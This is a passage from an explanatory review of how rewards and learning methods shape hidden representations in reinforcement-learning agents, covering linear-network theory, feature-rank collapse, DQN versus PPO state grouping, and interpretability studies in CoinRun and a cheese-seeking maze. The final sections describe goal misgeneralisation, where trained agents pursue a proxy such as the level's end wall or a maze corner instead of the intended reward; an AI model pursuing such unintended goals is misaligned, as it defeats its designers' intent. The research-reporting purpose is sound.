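The red ball's representation moves towards w_push. If it also has a component along w_pull, the network predicts some value for pulling the ball, the target is 0, and the negative error pushes the representation and w_pull apart. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, describe this as cooperation between weights that serve the same input–output relation and competition between weights that serve different ones. The competition drives different relations to perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. Here the representations of the two balls each end with a length of 1, and the cosine between them is 0, so the network codes the balls separately. An MDP homomorphism would merge the two balls by relabelling the actions, but this kind of learning cannot do so because the network's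 output labels are fixed.

In general, once learning has converged, the objects' hidden vectors span as many independent directions as the rank of the table of targets, which has a row for each output and a column for each object. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, each of which combines a weighting of the objects with a weighting of the outputs and has a strength s. The rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that the converged network devotes no weights to patterns with strength 0, so these patterns add no directions to the hidden vectors. If the hidden layer has fewer units than the rank, it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the others.

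The rank can be lower than the number of groups in the partition. Objects worth 1, 0.5 and 0 form three groups under bisimulation, but a table with one row has rank 1 at most. A linear network that starts from small weights and predicts a single value can therefore produce a shared or a magnitude code but never a separate one. If we add a box that gives a reward of 1 for either action to the two balls, the targets (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) also form three groups, but the rank is 2 and the box's vector lies midway between those of the balls.

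Between these extremes, the targets also determine the angle. Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that the matrix of dot products between the objects' outputs is the square of the matrix of dot products between their hidden vectors. For example, suppose the red ball gives a reward of 1 if pushed and 0.5 if pulled, and the blue ball does the reverse. The targets (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, but the hidden vectors have a cosine of 0.5, so the balls are further apart in the hidden layer than in their values.

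This example also shows that features separate in stages. Its table has a pattern of strength 1.5, in which both balls are good for both actions, and one of strength 0.5, in which the balls differ. A pattern that starts at a small size ε takes a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, the network needs about 4.9τ for what the balls have in common and 12.4τ for the difference. In between, it predicts 0.75 for either action on either ball, which overrates pulling the red ball and underrates pushing it. Saxe and colleagues derived similar temporary errors for a network that for a while credits salmon with the ability to fly, because it has learned what animals share before it has learned how birds and fish differ. An agent examined early in training may therefore have a coarser representation than the same agent examined later, under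 the same reward.

In 2013, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with tanh units, whose output levels off when their summed input is strongly positive or negative. These networks learned the patterns of one task at nearly the times the linear theory predicts, but the researchers cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. The theory also assumes fixed targets, whereas the targets in DQN change as the network's value estimates change.

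### Large initial weights

The derivation assumed that the initial weights were small enough to ignore. If they are large, training can fit the values without erasing the initial weights' influence, because it reduces the difference between the hidden representations of two equally valued objects only along w.

The effect can be calculated for a symmetric case. Let w and the four hidden vectors all start with length ℓ and at right angles to one another, which is roughly how random vectors in a wide layer are arranged. Under rule B with slow learning, and without an output bias, the final cosine between the balls is

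cos = (√(ℓ⁴ + 2) − ℓ²) / (√(ℓ⁴ + 2) + ℓ²)

| Initial length ℓ | Final cosine between the balls | Final length of each box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 3 |

The reward and the correct predictions are the same in every row. In the last row, the balls have a separate code, and the worthless boxes have vectors about as long as the balls', all left over from the random initialization.

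*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes two learning regimes, "rich" (small initial weights) and "lazy" (large initial weights). In the lazy regime, the weights into the hidden layer stay close to their initial values, most of the learning happens in the output weights, and the error falls quickly. In the rich regime, learning is slower and passes through plateaus, but the hidden features come to reflect the task. The review gives the example of networks trained to output either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a context signal. The lazy network's hidden layer reproduced the full grid of positions, while the rich network's compressed the irrelevant dimension in each context.

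The size of the starting weights also determines how well results from one agent apply to another. In Saxe and colleagues' 2018 simulations, two networks trained from different small weights had different individual units but nearly identical tables of similarities between items. Two networks trained from large weights ended with different tables, though they learned the same task.

Good performance does not show that an agent's features have adapted. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) cites an experiment in which two very wide networks controlled a simulated running robot about equally well. One was an ordinary network, and the other was a two-layer network replaced by its linear approximation around the initial weights, an idealised form of lazy learning.

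The starting point can also decide which of two equally rewarded behaviours a policy learns. Geodesic, a group that works on AI alignment, built a toy policy-gradient model with three behaviours, two of which earn the same high reward. Each update to a behaviour's score is proportional to its advantage over the average and to its current probability. If the two good behaviours start at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, their advantages are equal, but the first gets twice the update. The ratio between their probabilities keeps growing, and the likelier behaviour eventually dominates. Suppose a grid held only a rewarded red ball and an unrewarded blue box. Choosing by colour or by shape would earn the same reward, and on this model the agent would settle on whichever rule it followed more often at first. Geodesic stress that the model illustrates a possible effect and does not establish that it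 occurs in large networks.

### Nonlinear units and shared visual features

ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, can learn separate features for objects that have the same value. Suppose a unit's initial weights give a sum of 0.1 for the red ball and −0.1 for the blue. The unit responds only to the red ball, and because its slope is zero for negative sums, errors on the blue ball do not change its incoming weights. Training strengthens its response to red. Another unit whose initial sums have the opposite signs specialises in blue, so the network represents the balls separately even though the reward treats them alike. A tanh unit has much the same slope on both sides of zero, so errors on both balls change its weights and push it towards responding to what the balls have in common.

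*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared tanh and ReLU networks trained on four random clusters of inputs, two labelled 0 and two labelled 1. The tanh hidden layers took on the structure of the labels, while the ReLU layers kept more of the structure of the inputs. A classifier could read the trained labels from both, but its accuracy on other groupings of the clusters rose during training in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks. A linear network's weights would have moved only along the axis between the two classes. The networks were trained on fixed labels, so the result applies to agents only to the extent that a value target acts like a label. But game-playing networks usually use ReLU, so the linear theory probably overstates how fully equal rewards merge objects in them.

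The other simplification was an input in which the objects have nothing in common. In an image, the red ball shares its colour with one box and its shape with the other ball. If the linear network has four input features, red, blue, ball and box, and is trained under rule A, the first reward for the red ball strengthens the weights from "red" and "ball". The blue ball and the red box therefore each move half as far along w as the red ball does, although neither was rewarded. Learning from later errors corrects this only partly. With these features, a linear network's best predictions are 0.75 for the red ball, 0.25 for the blue ball and for the red box, and −0.25 for the blue box. The hidden vectors have the same proportions, so the blue ball and the red box each keep a third of the red ball's feature. To predict 1, 0, 0 and 0, the network needs a nonlinear unit that responds only to red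 and ball together.

If the red ball and the blue box gave a reward of 1 and the other two objects gave none, neither colour nor shape alone would predict value. Alleman and colleagues tested this "exclusive or" arrangement, and neither tanh nor ReLU networks formed a hidden layer organised by the label. One layer cannot bring together objects at opposite corners of the input space. When the researchers made the classes even slightly separable in the input, tanh networks switched to a layer organised by label, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Tanh networks needed greater separability to switch when the training inputs were noisy.

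Similarity in the input can also be mistaken for an effect of reward. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot gripper and plotted their hidden activations in three dimensions. After training, states with similar rewards lay close together. Some agents received compressed representations of the camera images from a separate network trained without reward. With these inputs, a policy network with random weights already showed the same ordering by reward, under four different initialization methods. The reward rose as the gripper neared the object, so states with similar rewards also looked similar. With raw images, the random network showed no such ordering, so training does seem to have produced it in that case.

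### When reward is rare

In a large grid, an agent may make thousands of moves before it receives a nonzero reward. Until then, the network can be right by predicting 0 everywhere. Training still changes the network during this period, because it corrects the random initial predictions toward 0.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what this does to hidden features in an idealised network with very many outputs, all with fixed random weights and all predicting the same values. One output removes only the component along its own weights, but many outputs between them cover every direction. With no reward, the features Φ of all states then follow

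Φ(t) = exp(−t (I − γP)) Φ(0)

where P is the table of transition probabilities between states and I is the identity matrix. For example, let γ be 0.9 and let each of two states lead to either with equal probability. The average of their two vectors shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the difference between them at a rate of 1. At t = 3, the average still has 74% of its original size and the difference only 5%. The layer loses the distinction between the states long before it falls silent, and eventually both vectors reach zero.

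*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) notes that a network can also predict zero without shrinking its features, by reducing its output weights. This stops further changes to the features, so the first reward then has little effect on them. An error of 1 moves a hidden vector by the learning rate times the output weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, output weights of length 0.01 move it by 0.001, while weights of length 1 move it by 0.1. In a linear network this only delays learning. If only the features have shrunk, the first reward still moves them at full strength, but Lyle and colleagues point to another risk in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. When features are close to zero, a unit's sum can more easily become negative for every input. Its slope is then zero everywhere, and it may never recover.

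To look for such losses in real agents, Lyle and colleagues defined feature rank. They record the last hidden layer for n states, divide the table of activations by √n, and count the singular values above a threshold such as 0.01. Two balls at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a feature rank of 2, and two balls with a shared or magnitude code have a rank of 1. Balls at (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) have a rank of 0, because both singular values are 0.007. An earlier measure divided by the largest singular value, so it could not detect a layer that was shrinking as a whole. Lyle and colleagues describe feature rank as a rough guide to how easily the network can tell states apart by changing only its output weights. This ability matters most when, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) puts it, an agent must distinguish "a handful of rewarding states from the vast non-rewarding majority".

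They compared several value-based agents on two Atari games: Pong, where points come often, and Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. Feature rank was higher in Pong, and several agents' representations collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge. As the calculation would suggest, the collapse was most severe in QR-DQN, which uses many outputs per action to predict a range of possible returns. Training extra outputs to predict random signals raised the rank, and also raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge. In a version of Pong with rarer feedback, one agent began to learn only after its collapsed features recovered. Among hard games, agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, though a high rank did not guarantee a good score. Rank also fell after the first 10 million frames in most of the 57 Atari games, not just those with rare reward.

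The remedy, InFeR, adds outputs that must keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values, which prevents the features from shrinking. It greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, even for an agent that used a very simple exploration strategy and had never scored in the game before. Simply giving the last layer a set of random features did not help, so the benefit came from how InFeR affected learning in the earlier layers. InFeR slowed progress in some other games, though much less in networks with a wider last hidden layer.

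Since then, researchers have disagreed about how much a loss of rank matters. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trained one network on several Atari games and found that the network's performance collapsed as the effective rank of its features fell. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) links inactive units to prediction targets that keep changing, and lists extra prediction tasks among the remedies that have worked. *R2R2* (2026) reports that normalising each layer's activations did not keep an agent from getting worse when it made 20 updates per step of experience. The agent's normalised score was 0.88, and adding a method that reduces redundancy between features raised it to 1.10. *R2R2* infers that the features had collapsed in a way that normalisation doesn't prevent.

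Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separated collapsing features from runaway value estimates, two symptoms that earlier work had often grouped together. They trained agents on simulated walking and running robots with up to 16 updates per step. On one task, value networks with more than three quarters of their hidden units inactive kept learning, and none diverged. On two other tasks, where only some runs diverged, early growth in the value estimates predicted divergence well, but the share of inactive units early in training predicted it no better than chance. The collapse still hurt performance, since periodically resetting the network gave a higher final return in all six paired comparisons. These robots receive informative rewards at almost every step, so the experiments do not show what happens to an agent that has yet to find any.

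The rank rule gives a reason to expect some low-rank networks to do well. A task that requires only one output value needs only one direction in the last hidden layer, so a layer that has lost the others may still have everything the current reward requires. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO agents on top of fixed random visual features, and they played Pong at expert level with only three to eight active units in a hidden layer. In Space Invaders, the number was 42. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge also had few features, but because they had not yet found the reward they needed to learn which features to keep.

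## Value learning and policy learning merge different things

In Halvagal and colleagues' maze, DQN and PPO had the same reward and the same layers up to the output, but they merged different sets of states. DQN gave similar activations to positions that play the same part in the task, even if they call for different moves, while PPO did so for positions that call for the same move.

### The labyrinth

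The maze copies a labyrinth that neuroscientists built for mice. Its corridors branch like a tree, and every path from the entrance to a dead end passes six two-way forks, so there are 2⁶ = 64 dead ends. The agent receives an image and moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves it in place. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and an attempt ends at the goal or after 200 moves.

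The image passes through two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 small filters, and then through two fully connected layers of 128 units each. DQN's network outputs one value for each action, while PPO's splits into an actor that outputs action probabilities and a critic that estimates the value of the state. The agents had the same learning rate and optimiser, but DQN trained for 10,000 episodes and PPO for 4 million moves.

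Halvagal and colleagues then recorded every layer's activations for every state and applied representational similarity analysis. They compared the average cosine similarity across all pairs of states with the averages for pairs that an MDP homomorphism merges after relabelling the actions and for pairs that have the same best action.

### Two ways of grouping the same maze

A maze with two forks to pass instead of six shows how these groupings differ. Its seven squares form an H. The start is in the middle of the crossbar, there is a fork at each end of the crossbar, and above and below each fork is a dead end. The goal is the upper right end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other six squares have these best moves and values:

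| Square | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right fork | Up | 1 |
| Lower right end | Up | 0.9 |
| Start | Right | 0.9 |
| Left fork | Right | 0.81 |
| Upper left end | Down | 0.729 |
| Lower left end | Up | 0.729 |

A homomorphism merges only the two left ends. Flipping the left side of the maze vertically swaps them, and the task stays the same if "up" and "down" are also swapped there. A homomorphism allows this because it can relabel actions differently in different states. The start and the lower right end have the same value, but they are not equivalent, because the start has two ways out and the lower right end has only one. Grouping states by best move instead merges the lower left end, four moves from the goal, with the right fork, one move from it.

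The outputs that each method trains suggest why it would favour one grouping. The action values for up, down, left and right are (0.656, 0.729, 0.656, 0.656) at the upper left end and (0.729, 0.656, 0.656, 0.656) at the lower left end. The distance between them is only 0.10, because bumping into a wall wastes just one move. The right fork has values of (1, 0.81, 0.81, 0.9), at a distance of 0.42 from the lower left end, although the best move at both is up. For a network that outputs the probabilities of an optimal policy, the two left ends are 1.41 apart, because the policy puts all its probability on a different move at each, while the distance between the lower left end and the right fork is 0.

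If hidden features follow the outputs, as they do in a linear network with small initial weights, value learning should give the two left ends similar representations, and policy learning should do the same for the squares where the agent moves up. But DQN can't merge the left ends completely, because identical activations would produce identical action values, and the agent would then make the wrong move at one of the two ends. PPO's actor could merge all the "up" squares if it didn't share layers with the critic, which has to predict different values for them. So the vectors within each group should be more similar to each other, but not identical.

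### What the two agents learned

In DQN's fully connected layers, equivalent states were represented more similarly than the average pair, while states with the same best action were close to the average. In PPO the pattern was reversed, both in the shared fully connected layers and in the two branches after them. The effect in DQN grew with depth in the tree. Deep positions are the most numerous, so they weigh most in the overall average.

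Similarity rose broadly in both agents early in training, and each then kept only some of the increase. The two agents diverged before performance peaked, so the difference did not depend on long training after they had mastered the maze.

DQN's hidden layer must have contained enough information to determine the best action, despite the low similarity between same-action states, because the agent solved the maze using those activations. This information probably made up a small part of the variance, as in the H-shaped maze, where the action values of the two left ends differ by only 0.073 in two of their four entries. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the rest of the variance.

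The two kinds of pairs overlap, so a network that grouped states purely by best action could seem to have learned the homomorphism. In the labyrinth, 2.4% of all pairs are equivalent under the homomorphism. Of all pairs, 30% share a best action, compared with 62% of the equivalent pairs. If such a network gave pairs a cosine of 0.5 when they shared a best action and 0 otherwise, its average would be 0.15 over all pairs but 0.31 over the equivalent pairs. DQN's result can't have arisen this way, because DQN's same-action pairs were hardly more similar than average.

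Grouping by equivalence is much less likely to be mistaken for grouping by action. Only 5% of same-action pairs are equivalent. If a network grouped states purely by equivalence, again with a cosine of 0.5 for equivalent pairs and 0 for the rest, its average cosine would be 0.025 over same-action pairs and 0.012 over all pairs. PPO's grouping by action therefore can't be a side effect of the homomorphism.

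By the same arithmetic, grouping by action should also have made PPO's equivalent pairs somewhat more similar, but they stayed near the average. Perhaps the 38% of equivalent pairs that need different actions ended up with strongly opposed vectors, which would cancel out the similarity of the rest.

### The objective or the data

DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their outputs. DQN is off-policy. It stores its last 50,000 moves and learns from random samples of them, including moves that an earlier version of the agent chose. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from what its current policy has just done. The resulting difference in the mixture of states they train on might by itself change what the two agents represent.

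To separate the explanations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA(n), which predicts action values like DQN but learns on-policy like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four levels of forks, started each attempt at a random position, and retrained DQN and PPO under the same conditions. Like DQN and unlike PPO, the SARSA(n) agent showed increased similarity between equivalent states. Both value-based agents also showed some extra similarity between same-action states, but less than PPO did. On-policy learning was evidently not enough to produce PPO's pattern.

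One complication with the control is that Halvagal and colleagues added a shaping reward based on distance to the goal, because reward information travels back from the goal slowly in this kind of learning. The shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and since equivalent states are equally far from the goal, it also preserves their equivalence. But it gives the agent information about distance at every move, which may make it easier to group states by distance than if the agent received a reward only at the end.

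Separate evidence comes from a comparison within a single agent. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels each, and gave the actor and the critic separate networks. Both networks then learn from the same moves, one to choose actions and the other to predict value. Garcin and colleagues estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and compared each network with the hidden layers of an ordinary PPO agent, which the actor and critic share:

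| What the activations carry information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Which state follows which | −96% | +324% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The actor specialised in actions, and the critic in values and in how states follow one another. Garcin and colleagues explain this with the example of an assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The most compressed representation that still supports the best policy has only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's best representation has one state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts remain. That representation is not enough to determine whether the current part is defective. A shared layer with limited capacity may be unable to support both the actor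 and the critic.

The +37% in the actor's column is surprising because a network that only chooses actions has no direct reason to gain information about value. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates help decide which actions PPO reinforces, and a separate critic led the agent to observations with more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. So the learning objective can also change a representation indirectly, by changing which observations the agent encounters.

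In the labyrinth, PPO's actor and critic shared their layers, and the grouping by action persisted even in the critic's branch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how either the actor or the critic can dominate the training of such a network. If the critic's errors dominate, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. A PPO agent that gives its critic's errors more weight might therefore learn representations more like DQN's.

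Grouping by action does not require reward. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) includes a toy example in which a network learns to copy an expert that switches a moving object's acceleration between extreme settings. Copying this expert means classifying each input by its correct action, and the vectors in the network's last hidden layer clustered by action.

Image classifiers show the same effect, known as neural collapse, late in training. The vectors of each class converge on their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) gives the cosine between any two of the K class averages, after subtracting the overall average, as −1/(K − 1), which is −1/3 for four actions and −1 for two. It also cites a proof that when the classes are ranks on a scale, their averages lie along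 a single line in order of rank. This arrangement resembles the magnitude code of a linear network with a single value output. Like the linear theory, these results assume fixed targets.

### Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues looked for the same difference in two other tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reversing all positions and velocities gives a mirror-image state that requires the opposite push. They compared each of 500 random states with its mirror image. The optimal policy is not available in either task, so they counted two states as having the same action if the trained agent chose the same action in both.

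In both DQN and PPO, representations of states with the same action had high similarity and those of states with opposite actions had negative similarity, much as expected under neural collapse with two classes. Only DQN also made mirror images more similar than random pairs. The labyrinth result does not carry over unchanged, because DQN grouped states by action too. PPO's actor and critic were separate networks, so the critic could not have changed the actor's features through shared weights.

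For Pong, Halvagal and colleagues used publicly available trained agents and flipped game screens from top to bottom. DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random pairs, and no more similar for screens with the same action. PPO's activations were more similar for screens with the same action, but only near the end of the network, and most of all in the actor's branch. Nearly any policy network would group states by action in the layer that computes the action, so this is weaker evidence than the labyrinth result, where the pattern was already present in the shared layers. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that the mirror effect may be weak partly because each convolutional filter covers only a small part of the screen. The flip is also only an approximate symmetry, chosen by hand, and Pong may have many others.

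### Does the difference affect transfer?

If DQN represents a symmetry that two games share, its features might be more useful in the second game than PPO's, which depend on which action to take. Halvagal and colleagues trained both agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another game for 20 million more. They did this with three random seeds and compared the results with agents trained only on the second game. The average scores over the last 200 episodes were:

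| First game → second game | DQN without → with pretraining | PPO without → with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

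Pretraining raised DQN's score in five of six cases and PPO's in one. Most of DQN's gains were small, and only one, in Breakout after pretraining on Space Invaders, exceeded the standard deviation of the score without pretraining. In Pong, pretraining on Space Invaders lowered DQN's score by more than all its gains combined, although scores in different games are not directly comparable. QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of returns, improved by 0.39 and 0.54 in Breakout but lost 1.39 in Pong after pretraining on Space Invaders.

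Halvagal and colleagues note that the symmetry changes direction between Space Invaders and Pong but stays the same between Space Invaders and Breakout, where DQN gained most. This doesn't explain the whole table, because DQN also gained both ways between Breakout and Pong, where the symmetry changes direction.

Halvagal and colleagues also trained agents on observations rotated in line with each game's symmetry. DQN's performance held up better than PPO's. When they pretrained agents for much longer, 200 million steps on the first game, transfer was neutral or negative for many agents, though this experiment had only one seed. They suspect that these networks had partly lost the ability to learn.

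The reported link between homomorphisms and transfer is a correlation. DQN and PPO also explore differently, reuse data differently and lose plasticity at different rates, and any of these differences could affect performance on the second game. One could test the link directly by training PPO with an additional objective that gives equivalent states similar representations, then checking whether transfer improves. If it didn't, DQN's advantage would have to come from something else.

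### Tasks described in a prompt

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether a language model groups the states of a maze that it knows only from a description. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, a text version of a smaller maze with 15 locations and asked it to navigate to a fixed goal. They numbered the locations randomly so that the names gave no clue to the layout. They then varied the starting location, recorded the hidden activations just after the prompt named that location, and applied the same similarity analysis.

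Halvagal and colleagues described the same maze in six formats, including a tree drawn in text characters, lists of connections in order or shuffled, and a list of the path to each location. States with the same best action had similar activations in every format, from early layers to the last. Equivalent states were more similar only when the prompt made the layout visible. This comparison used states at the same depth in the tree as a stricter baseline than the average pair, because similar activations might reflect only depth. Equivalent states clearly exceeded this baseline with the text drawing, and to a lesser extent with the ordered list of connections.

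The experiment shows that the wording of a task can change which states a network treats as similar without changing its weights. It does not show how reward affected the model during training, because it did not include a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. Companies commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models after pretraining. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that this may move the models towards grouping states by action, but they did not test it. A network trained to predict text may also group situations by the next move because, like a classifier, it has to choose among outputs.

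A network doing in-context reinforcement learning adapts to a new environment by reading a record of earlier moves and rewards, while its weights stay fixed. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained by supervised learning to output the optimal action in such tasks. They examined its hidden representations before and after setting every reward in the record to 0.

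With the rewards removed, the representations in open grids still matched the layout of the environment about as well as before, but in tree-shaped mazes the match changed more. Removing the rewards also sometimes changed how far the rewarded state lay from the others. Fang and Rajan have doubts about the measure they used to compare representations with the layout, so the difference between the two kinds of environment may be partly an artefact.

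The weights stayed the same throughout, and they came from training in which the correct answers depended on the reward's location. So the experiment can't show what features the network would have developed without reward. It does suggest that once a network has learned to build a map of an environment, the map need not depend much on the reward described in its current input. In the labyrinth, by contrast, DQN's representation of a position and its estimate of the distance to the goal came from the same weights, and moving the goal would have required retraining them.

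### One goal and no choice of objects

Halvagal and colleagues compared learning methods under a fixed reward and did not test how changing the reward affects any one method. Their labyrinth rewards the agent for reaching one place and contains no objects that differ in value. The detailed evidence on equivalent states comes from this labyrinth and a smaller version of it, while Cartpole and Pong have only approximate mirror symmetries. They also relied on cosine similarity alone and did not study agents that learn an explicit model of their environment.

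The game with one ball at a time, worth 1 if red and 0.5 if blue, would separate the two influences more clearly, because colour affects the value of a state but not the best move. One could train DQN and PPO on this game and on a version in which both balls are worth 1, with PPO's actor and critic in separate networks. Comparing the results would show how much of the difference between the representations of red and blue comes from the reward and how much from the learning objective. If the argument from the outputs is right, changing the blue ball's reward should change DQN's representation of colour much more than that of PPO's actor.

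## Rewarding one object or several: what has been found inside game-playing agents

Several groups have studied agents in games with more than one kind of object, where researchers can examine which objects get hidden features and which share them. Most of these agents learned with PPO on Procgen games. In the simplest of these, only one object gives a reward.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game and examined what it had learned. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel's activations form a map of where one pattern occurs in the image.

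The researchers estimated how much each part of these maps raised or lowered the network's value estimate, and combined channels that tended to be active together. In the third layer, these combinations corresponded to recognisable things, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies, boxes and the ends of platforms. So although the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, it had features for many other objects. Most of these objects affect whether the agent reaches the coin, much as the worthless boxes matter under rule A.

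To check that the agent used these features, the researchers edited its weights to blind it to one kind of object. Blinding it to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76% and hardly changed its other losses. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the image, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws.

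The researchers also trained networks on fixed sets of levels of different sizes. The reward was the same for all of them, and every network completed more than 99% of its training levels:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Each row averages two networks. For the last column, two researchers judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects. Such a network can use the background to recognise individual levels, so it distinguishes more than the reward requires.

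This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun fits this pattern, since it randomises the arrangement of objects but draws them from a small set of pictures. The interpretable features were at the level of objects, while the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised colour patterns. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their ratings were subjective, and for one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater accepted 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. Still, the experiment suggests that the same reward can lead to object features or to memorised backgrounds, depending on how varied the levels are.

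In the early Atari maps, screens with similar activations often looked alike, a weakness that varied levels also help with. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained agents on four Procgen games and clustered each game's states. In Ninja, where the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom, each cluster contained similar stretches of play from levels with different layouts. Fifteen people each watched clips from two games' clusters and rated how interpretable the clusters were. Average ratings were around 4 out of 5 or higher.

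However, the clustering module helped form these clusters. Zhang and colleagues trained it together with the agent, and it tightened the clusters in the agent's features and passed each state's cluster label to the policy. When they mapped the features of an ordinary PPO agent, they saw no clear clusters. Their result shows that a network can group states this way and play well, but not that reward alone produces the grouping.

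### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with a simpler task. The agent controlled a mouse in a maze and received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere and selected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A model that used only three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. For a given path length, the agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line.

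A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues compared these maps for different cheese positions and found 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

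Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the agent's average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. Placing real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have other cheese-tracking features that Mini and colleagues did not find.

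They also calculated the difference in the whole layer's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to approach the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. The agent's attraction to cheese is evidently not a simple quantity that can be increased and decreased at will.

The name "cheese channels" may be too specific, because the channels might represent any object the agent could walk to rather than cheese in particular. The mazes contained no second object to collect, such as a key or a coin, so the experiments could not show whether one would activate the same channels.

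### When several features predict the same reward

The agent's occasional preference for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained the agent, use the term this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

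The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is a version of CoinRun in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even an agent trained without those levels missed the coin less often than it would have if it couldn't see it, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

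During training, "at the coin", "at the end wall" and "far to the right" all predicted the reward, so an agent could use any of these features without making more errors. The actor and the critic relied on different ones. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

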